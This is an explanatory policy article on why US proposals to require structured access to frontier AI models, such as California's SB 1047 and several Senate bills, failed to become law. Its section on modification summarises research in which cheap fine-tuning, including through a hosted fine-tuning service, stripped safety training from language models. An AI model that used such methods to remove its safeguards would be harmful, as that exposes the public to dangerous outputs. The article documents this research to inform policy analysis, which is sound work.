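# Why proposals to mandate structured access for frontier AI models failed to become law

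## What would a structured access mandate require?

Structured access means letting people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model through a service its developer controls, without giving them a copy of the model. From 2023 to 2025, researchers, advocacy groups and some legislators in the United States proposed rules that would have required this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. None of the proposals became law. Some would have forbidden developers to publish such models, and others would have imposed duties that a developer could not carry out once a model was public.

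### Model weights and why publication is final

The component at issue is the model's weights. A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long chain of calculations, and the weights are the numbers that determine how those calculations come out. The developer sets them by training the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs serve the objective. Large models have tens of billions of weights or more. Training them is slow and expensive, but the resulting files are easy to copy.

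An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). "Open source" is a stricter term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-source model as one that also comes with components such as source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many releases advertised as open leave out the training data or the full code. The weights matter most for regulators because anyone with them can run and retrain the model without repeating the original training.

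*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can alter the model in ways its developer never planned by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), compressing it, or merging it with other models, all of which take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. They can also run it on their own machines. This lets a hospital use the model without sending patient records to a technology company, but it also prevents the developer from seeing what anyone does with it.

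Advocates of restriction worry most about alterations that remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues did something similar with about 100 training examples. Hosted models are vulnerable too, as Zhan and colleagues showed by removing a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning service. A host can shut down such a service, but nobody can take back a modified copy on someone else's computer.

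NTIA illustrated the difficulty of withdrawing a released model with the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, can delete a file from its own site, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. Licence terms do little to control what people do with their copies. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes even though the licence expressly prohibited this. NTIA also noted that large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so a takedown request may still limit their use even if people keep their copies.

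### From closed model to open weights

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of access arrangements, from systems a company keeps for internal use, through hosted services, to the release of weights, data and code together. Users of a hosted service type into a website, or connect other software through an application programming interface (API), and get the model's output back. The paper puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

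*Structured Access* (2022), by Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, gives the fullest account of the middle of this range. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. An open release defeats both, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer tried to prevent.

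Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage; those it banned, such as spam; and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules by monitoring how customers used the model and cutting off those who broke them. It could also change the rules later, or withdraw a capability that turned out to be unsafe. Shevlane considered this especially important, arguing that developers are bad at forecasting a technology's effects before they deploy it, and that those effects shift as other tools appear.

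Structured access rests on a distinction between a model as information and a model as a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Withholding only part of the information does not achieve this. When Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not use the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. Shevlane allowed that a developer could build structured access into software on the user's own machine, for instance by encrypting the weights, but called this an "uphill struggle" compared with hosting.

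Staged release is sometimes grouped with structured access, but it is a different practice. The developer widens access in stages, so that researchers have time to find problems before the next one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing smaller versions of the model first. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because anyone who downloaded a version could modify it freely. A law requiring staged release would therefore delay the publication of weights without necessarily preventing it.

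One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the services. Shevlane accepted this but replied that open release lets each user do as they like with a model without giving anyone a say over how others use it. On this view, the remedy is public control over access decisions. One option the chapter raised was "legal backing", with governments setting the standards for deployment. This answer is incomplete because open weights also spread some commercial power. NTIA credited them with bringing less wealthy organisations into AI research and reducing a few large developers' control of the market. Still, Shevlane's argument shows how a practice that companies had adopted voluntarily became a candidate for law.

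### Four legal forms

**A ban on publishing weights.** The simplest mandate would expressly bar developers from making the weights of any model above some threshold available for download. This rule is easy to state because it requires no judgement about the particular model, but for the same reason it would cover harmless models above the threshold and miss harmful ones below it. NTIA noted that people already make AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children with models far smaller than the ones its report covered.

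A licensing rule would allow open release only with an agency's prior approval, so its effect would depend on the agency's test. If applicants must show that they can monitor users or withdraw the model, no open-weight developer can pass, and the rule amounts to a ban on open release. If the agency instead assesses what the model could do after outsiders retrain it, weaker models would pass and stronger ones might not. NTIA also listed milder variants, including government review of the licence terms that accompany published weights.

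California's Senate Bill 1047 is the standard example of a mandate that developers might be unable to meet once they publish a model's weights. As Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have required developers of covered models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included "all copies and derivative models" on all computers within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". If "a person" meant anyone, a developer that had published its weights could not comply, because it cannot switch off copies that other people hold. If it meant only the developer, the difficulty largely disappears. The text did not settle which reading was right.

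The duty ended once the developer could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. This left only a narrow route to open release, because the developer had to account for later modification by others, including the removal of safeguards. The bill did not expressly prohibit open weights, but on the broad reading of "a person", it would have effectively barred them for any model that could not qualify for this determination.

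**Export control.** Weights on a public website are available in every country, so an export control with no exception for publication would also bar open release in effect. The Biden administration's rule exempted open-weight models. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that companies would need authorisation to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to a broad set of countries, while open-weight models were "not subject to controls". Even a closed model was exempt if the best open-weight models were more powerful. The full text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), ended its data-centre guidelines with an exemption for the "intentional publication" of weights. A company could therefore have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign data centre but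 not to publish them worldwide. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks the rule as defunct.

Export controls need not include such an exemption. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, a bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned exporting any AI model, including open models, to China or importing one from there. A developer probably could not comply with that and still post weights on a site that people in China can reach.

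### How a compute threshold works

Most of these rules apply only when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. American proposals often set it at 10^26 operations.

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. At 10^20 operations a second, a cluster would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, an illustrative figure, the same cluster would need about 29 days.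 The threshold therefore represents roughly a month's work for a very large installation, far beyond what a university laboratory or a small company could ordinarily afford.

The bill added a second condition, that the computation cost more than $100 million. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly that much. If the price halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, which would then apply only to runs of more than 2 × 10^26 operations.

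Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, but it is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models that it would once have covered. SB 1047 as introduced tried to deal with this by also covering any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total. It also requires officials to consider gains in efficiency when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it. Raising the threshold can spare harmless models from regulation, but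 it doesn't help cover dangerous models that need less computation.

### Evaluator access is a separate rule

A rule that lets government evaluators examine a model before release does not by itself limit who may obtain the weights afterwards. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Deploying a model without doing so would have cost at least $1 million a day, and "deploy" expressly included open-source release. But the bill gave the department no power to refuse a release because of a bad result, so a developer that had met these obligations could still have published its weights.

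In July 2026 the two ideas were confused in public. Critics accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of supporting a ban on open weights. *Responsibility follows control* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this. He called open-weight models a "public good" so long as they lack dangerous capabilities, and backed compulsory safety tests for any model that is capable enough, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. The suspicion has some basis, because a testing rule becomes a licence once the tester can withhold approval. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to licensing than a pure disclosure rule does, because it treats the release of weights as an example of a change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

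Disclosure rules are even further from a structured access mandate. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) defined open-weights release and hosted service as two "distribution modes" and let the developer choose between them. It would require the biggest spenders on AI research to publish their safety policies. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a transparency bill in that state would similarly require developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without setting particular standards for them to meet.

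### What "failed" can mean

A proposal can fail at several points, and the cause may differ at each. Governors usually explain their vetoes, but a committee can decline to consider a bill without giving a reason.

Some ideas never became bills. Shevlane suggested "legal backing" in the conclusion of an academic chapter. In a July 2024 report, NTIA listed mandatory staged release among the government's options but recommended against restricting the availability of weights at that time.

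Other proposals reached a legislature and stopped there without a vote. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, though it concerned testing, is an example of this common outcome. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), a bill-tracking page, lists its latest action as referral to committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced. A bill that stalls this way may still resurface, as a later draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains a title whose section headings match those of the testing bill.

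A bill can also advance after losing the provision that mattered, as SB 1047 did. In the version the California Legislature passed in August 2024, "full shutdown" covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it no longer applied to copies held by others. The bill kept a narrower restriction, which prohibited developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill.

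## What was proposed, and how did each proposal end?

Two 2023 papers set out the idea before legislators did, but neither contained a draft law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers of frontier models, and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al.) argued that some models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, and that governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

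More concrete proposals followed within months. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a licensing framework in September 2023 (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). In February 2024, the company Gladstone AI completed an action plan for the State Department to review (Harris, Harris and Beall, *Defense in Depth*, 2024). In April, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, released a complete draft statute (*Model Legislation*, 2024). Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released a framework the same month (AGORA, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, 2024). Romney's group turned it into a bill that December (U.S. Senate, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*). Of all the proposals in the table, only California's SB 1047 came to a vote.

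| Proposer | Date | Provision on weights | Legal form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | Identified open release as one way dangerous capabilities spread | Standards and reporting, possibly with licences | Remained a research paper |
| Seger and colleagues | September 2023 | Some models too risky to publish, at least at first | Government oversight where stakes are high | Remained a research report |
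| Blumenthal and Hawley (framework) | September 2023 | None | Licences and export controls | Remained a framework |
| Wiener (SB 1047) | February 2024 | At first, a shutdown duty that arguably reached every copy; later, a ban on release at unreasonable risk | Safety duties enforced in court | Passed both houses; governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Harris and colleagues, for Gladstone AI | February 2024 | Ban on publishing the weights of advanced models | Recommended prohibition, possibly with prison terms | Remained an advisory report |
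| Center for AI Policy | April 2024 | Separate permit to hold weights | Permits from a new federal agency | Remained a model bill; revised version in 2025 |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King (framework) | April 2024 | Open release for low-risk models, restricted access for riskier ones | Tiered licences | Led to the bill below |
| Romney and four others (S. 5616) | December 2024 | Open release counted as deployment, which officials could prohibit | Review before release | Died in committee |
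| Hawley and Blumenthal (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Open release allowed only to developers taking part in federal testing | Compulsory testing | No action after referral to committee, as of June 2026 |

Only Gladstone AI proposed an explicit ban on publishing weights. The Romney framework, the Romney bill and the Center for AI Policy's draft would have let officials refuse open release of a particular model, and all three explicitly mentioned open source. SB 1047 would have restricted open release through general safety duties. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have restricted it only by implication, if at all. The two senators' later bill would have let developers publish once they had complied with the testing programme.

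### From licensing frameworks to Senate bills

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as its example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The framework also called for export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries.

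The framework does not mention open source or weights, but both of these measures could have affected open release. A developer that publishes a model's weights will not learn of many incidents it would have to report, and anyone in China can download the weights. Whether either problem would have blocked open release depended on details the senators left for later. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The bill the two senators introduced in 2025 required testing instead of licences.

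Gladstone AI's plan was much more direct. It recommended outlawing the publication of advanced models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty, according to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models US report proposes radical measures*, which summarizes TIME magazine's reporting. A new federal agency would set the plan's compute threshold, perhaps slightly above the computation used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the leading models of the time. Edouard and Jeremie Harris expected many people in the industry to find their recommendations too harsh. The State Department's involvement made the plan look more official than it was. Its title page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the department or the US government.

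The Center for AI Policy offered Congress a draft bill to carry out part of this plan. Its first published page on the draft, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), linked the bill to one of the plan's "lines of effort". The bill used permits where Gladstone AI had recommended a flat ban. *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review by the blogger thezvi, describes the bill's tiers. Systems trained with less than 10^24 operations would start in the lowest tier of concern, with no restrictions. Developers of systems in the next tier would have to test them every month. "High-concern" systems were those with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier. Their developers would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment.

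A weights permit would cover one set of weights. Officials would assess, among other things, how well the applicant prevented theft and kept the weights away from people without their own permits. An applicant that planned to post the weights on a public website would do badly on this. But the bill also required officials to consider the benefits of open-source development along with its risks, and it ruled out automatic decisions. Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, relied on these protections in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. He denied that the bill would force all open-source projects to track their users, and pointed out that it exempted them from application fees and required regulators to apply the safety rules fairly.

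The blogger thezvi supported most of the bill's core ideas but thought these protections could not preserve open release in the high-concern tier. Applicants for a deployment permit would need plans to trace how people used the system, prevent later changes that made it more dangerous, monitor it, and shut it down if necessary. By thezvi's count, an open-weight model would fail five of the eight criteria. This reading is more convincing, because waiving an application fee does not help a developer that cannot meet the permit conditions. But the draft left the decision to officials, who could have approved an open release if they gave its benefits enough weight.

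Anyone who trained a system after officials refused a permit would have faced 10 to 25 years in prison. The bill would also have let the government seize model weights in an emergency. A year later, the Center for AI Policy released a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, again as a resource for lawmakers.

The Romney framework was the congressional text closest to structured access as Shevlane had described it. Developers would need a licence to release a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The type of licence would determine how widely they could share the model. The framework suggested open-source release for low-risk models and "vetted customers or limited public use" for riskier ones. Officials would consider only whether the developer had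 built in sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

The senators sent the framework in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Jack Reed). They left open which agency would issue the licences, suggesting the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body like the committee that reviews foreign investment. By December they had settled on Commerce, and Senator Maggie Hassan had joined them. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan) presents the bill as based on the earlier framework.

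The bill dropped the graded licences. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office would design an evaluation, and developers would run it, submit the results and notify the office that they wanted to deploy the model. The office could then open a review and would have to finish it within 90 days. Its head could prohibit deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Developers could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. The bill defined "deploy" to include releasing an open-source model, so these rules applied to published weights.

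The evaluation would compare each model with a baseline, which the bill defined as what a person could do without access to any frontier model it covered. This is similar to a test of marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to what people could already do with closed models, the internet and other tools. The bill's test was stricter because its baseline left out closed frontier models, so an open-weight model could count as increasing the risk even if a company already sold the same capability through an API.

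It is less clear how the review would have worked for open weights. Reviewers were to judge whether a model had sufficient safeguards against dangerous outputs, but the bill did not specify whether they should assume that users would remove those safeguards. If so, they would have had to judge a dangerous open-weight model as though it had none. The bill also did not expressly require developers to wait for the review to finish before deploying a model. It banned the deployment of models that the office had already prohibited and let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines later. A developer that published weights during a review could have made any later prohibition useless.

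Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and he left the Senate, so none of this was debated. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a tracking page, lists the introduction as the only action, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists the bill as defunct. Because so little time was left, the bill's failure is almost no evidence of whether senators objected to restricting open weights.

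When Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, they defined "deploy" in almost the same words as Romney's bill. Romney's bill would have allowed deployment to be prohibited, while the newer bill only required developers to take part in testing. A developer might still have been unsure when it was free to publish, because the newer bill did not specify what taking part involved or how long the tests could last.

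The testing programme was meant to gather evidence for later rules. Developers would receive a formal report on the risks the tests identified. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal had called for licences in 2023, but this bill would only require a study that might recommend them. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill beyond referring it to committee.

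### Which models SB 1047 covered

California's legislators got much further. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Outside organisations can formally sponsor bills in California, and an Assembly committee analysis lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors of SB 1047.

The final text dropped the introduced bill's alternative test, which was based on a model's performance, and used only the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. This mattered for open-weight developers, many of whom try to match the leading models at lower cost. The original bill could have covered a developer that achieved 2024's frontier performance for $50 million, but the final one would not have.

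From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, a state body, would have updated the compute threshold every year. It could not have changed the $100 million minimum, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. The agency could have exempted more models by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would not have brought in models that cost less than the minimum, however dangerous they were.

The bill concerned only "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human supervision, if the same actions by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could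 reasonably find elsewhere. This was a limited marginal-risk test, since a developer could publish a model that repeated textbook material without being responsible for what readers did with it.

### Copies outside the developer's control

One of the main disputes over SB 1047 was whether it would have prevented open release. Opponents described the bill as a threat to open-source AI, while supporters replied that its shutdown duty did not apply to copies in other people's hands. The supporters were right about the shutdown duty in the final text, which the California Legislature had limited to copies under the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty in much the same way, referring to models that firms "directly control".

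Some other duties also excluded derivatives that developers did not control. Developers had to protect the derivatives they controlled against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. They also had to report safety incidents affecting the covered model, or derivatives they controlled, within 72 hours. Incidents included theft and "inadvertent release" of the weights, but not deliberate release, so publishing the weights would not in itself have been an incident.

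The only shutdown duty that could affect copies held by others applied to data centres. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster had to be able to shut down whatever the customer was running on it. This might have covered a company running a downloaded model on a very large scale, but it would not have covered someone running a copy on a few rented chips.

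The duties governing release were broader. Before making a model available, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put in place safeguards to prevent the model "and covered model derivatives" from doing so. The ban on release at unreasonable risk also covered risks from derivatives. None of these provisions was limited to copies the developer controlled, and an unmodified copy on someone else's computer counted as a derivative.

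Whether a developer could lawfully publish its weights would have depended on what the model could do. If testing showed that even a modified version could not give meaningful help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, publication would probably have been lawful. For a more dangerous model, the developer would have had to rely on safeguards. The bill required the safety protocol to describe how testing assessed the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards. A company offering the model through an API could point to its monitoring and its power to cut off users. Without those controls, a company publishing the same model's weights would have struggled to show that the remaining risk was reasonable.

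To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts could have compared its safety protocol with those of companies that had comparably powerful models. If those companies kept their weights private, an open-weight developer's precautions might have looked weak next to theirs, though the comparison would not have been conclusive. The bill would also have required developers to reassess their safeguards every year, but a developer that had published a model's weights could not have changed the safeguards in copies people had already downloaded.

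The financial penalties were modest compared with the harms at issue. The state attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the $100 million threshold. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap, and court orders, which could have stopped a planned release but not undone a past one.

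### Fine-tuned versions

SB 1047 would have divided responsibility between the original developer and people who later retrained the model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties for it. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that much computation costs $30 million. Only large companies would have reached that threshold, so almost everyone who adapts open-weight models would have been exempt from those duties.

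The bill made the original developer responsible for smaller modifications, but its wording, taken literally, left out any copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the price used above, the definition would have covered only fine-tuning runs costing between $10 million and $30 million. Lermen and colleagues removed a model's safety training for under $200, far below that range.

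This was probably a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to remove safeguards. It might not have helped the original developer much. A critical harm could be one that the covered model itself had "materially enabled", and the required tests had to account for fine-tuning of any size. A court could therefore have held a developer responsible for publishing a model that others could cheaply make dangerous. The developer could have replied that the minimum cost for derivatives was deliberate. Because the bill was vetoed, the question was never settled.

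### What the amendments removed

The legislature amended Wiener's bill repeatedly. By April 16, 2024, senators had amended it three times, according to the California Legislature's text of that date, which changed "Systems" in the title to "Models". The most important change for open weights narrowed the shutdown duty so that a developer could meet it even after publishing a model's weights.

The amendments also removed the positive safety determination. This helped open-weight developers less than the narrower shutdown duty did, and it left some worse off. The developer of a very large but harmless model could have used the determination in the original bill to avoid the shutdown duty. The final bill would have required every developer of a covered model to keep a safety protocol, review it annually and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. An open-weight developer could have met these requirements,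 but they would have applied even to a model that posed little danger.

The planned regulator also changed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, described a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, which the Assembly committee analysis called the Frontier Model Division. A later amendment gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. One seat was for a member of the open-source community. The board would approve the thresholds and auditing rules that the Government Operations Agency wrote, but the bill did not require either body to approve a model before its release.

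In its final form, SB 1047 would have allowed developers to publish the weights of models that they could show posed little danger, even after modification, and made it legally risky to publish the most dangerous ones. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024), published by the law firm Fenwick shortly before the veto, similarly concluded that the bill was not specifically directed at open models but could significantly affect the publication of weights. Critics who called the bill a ban on open weights had a much stronger case against the February text than against the one that reached the governor.

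### The votes and the veto

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 on May 21, 2024. The Assembly amended the bill and passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 the next day. The bill failed because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The bill's text supports this objection, since its $100 million minimum would have permanently excluded such models. But the objection is a reason to cover more models, which would have made the law more burdensome for open-weight developers, most of whom worked below the threshold.

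He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The duties did apply to the whole model whatever its use. But the bill dealt with harms such as biological weapons, which depend more on what a model can do than on the setting in which a business deploys it. A rule based on use would also be hard to apply to open weights, because a developer who publishes them does not know where people will use them. Such a rule would mostly bind users and leave the decision to publish unregulated.

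Newsom also refused to accept a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. NTIA had concluded two months earlier that there was "not sufficient evidence" on marginal risk to justify restricting weights. Newsom did not cite that conclusion in his veto message, and referred instead to guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the state's own studies of threats to its infrastructure. He also did not mention the bill's provisions for adapting to new evidence, which included annual updates to the compute threshold and a requirement to consider which models experts had identified as likely to cause critical harm.

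Newsom expressed concern for the industry throughout the message. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He did not estimate what compliance would cost or identify a project that the bill would have stopped, so it is unclear from the message how much this concern weighed against his other objections.

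Newsom still supported regulating AI. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. He openly disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve, and pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

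The veto message never mentions open source, model weights or the shutdown duty. These may still have influenced the governor's decision, since governors need not list every reason for a veto. But this was the only structured access proposal to reach a governor, and the objections he stated would have applied equally if every developer had kept its weights private.

Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of the members of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed with 48 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate. The California Legislature did not override the veto, and its last recorded action on SB 1047, dated September 29, 2024, lists consideration of the veto as pending. A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places SB 53 among state laws and bills that centre on publishing safety frameworks.

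## Did lobbying defeat the mandates?

Many supporters of SB 1047 blamed lobbyists for Newsom's veto. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece written just after the veto, makes their case forcefully. The bill had passed both houses easily, with backing from scientists, unions, actors and AI company employees, and polls showed strong public support for regulating AI. The opponents were fewer but rich, with better access to the governor. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm heavily invested in AI, led the campaign against the bill and hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, reportedly lobbied hard against it too. On this account, a governor with presidential ambitions could not risk making enemies of them.

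Lobbying is a plausible explanation because the costs of a mandate would fall heavily on a few companies, while each person who might otherwise suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic would benefit only slightly. The companies therefore have far more reason to lobby against a mandate than any member of the public has to campaign for one.

Still, a veto that follows a lobbying campaign might have happened without it. The case that lobbying changed the outcome is stronger if officials adopted a specific change that a company had asked for, or gave reasons that match the company's own. It is weaker if the same companies lobbied just as hard on a similar proposal and lost.

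Most of the federal proposals can't be used to test whether lobbying defeated the mandates. The Romney and Hawley–Blumenthal bills stalled without anyone needing to campaign against them, though senators may have expected industry opposition and put their effort elsewhere.

### What the opponents wanted

Companies that publish weights had the most direct interest in defeating the mandates. Meta gives away its Llama models, and Mistral built its reputation on open releases. A mandate would have stopped them from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Investors had a related interest, because many start-ups build products on open models and could not afford to train their own. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in Mistral.

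Chip and cloud companies gain from open models even if they never make one. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Cloud companies can rent computers to customers who want to run a downloaded model.

OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, even though they earn money from closed models and a ban on open weights would have removed some of their cheapest competition. The bill's audits, safety duties and liability would have applied to their own models, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules instead of the states. A large part of the lobbying against SB 1047 was therefore not about open weights. These two companies would still have had most of their reasons to oppose the bill if it had exempted open models completely.

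Some opponents were defenders of open research rather than companies protecting a product. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long promoted open-source software, objected that the bill would shut out small developers, universities and nonprofits. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made a similar complaint on behalf of academic researchers. Both had financial ties to the industry. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from a search agreement with Google, and Li had co-founded a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz backed. But both had defended open research long before the bill, so these ties don't explain their views well.

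### The money on both sides

Lobbying disclosures give only a rough idea of how much organisations lobbied on the mandates. Organisations that lobby in California must report their spending each quarter and name the bills they worked on, but they need not divide the total between bills. Federal rules don't require that breakdown either. OpenAI reported about $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Meta reported more than $24 million. Meta's total also covered subjects such as privacy and children's safety, and neither figure includes lobbying in Sacramento.

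Campaign donations are also easy to misread. Transformer describes Google as a major donor to three of the House Democrats who opposed SB 1047: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Federal law forbids companies from giving directly to candidates, so figures like these combine gifts from a company's political action committee with gifts from its employees. All three also represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many voters work in technology, so they had reason to worry about the bill's effect on the local economy even without the donations.

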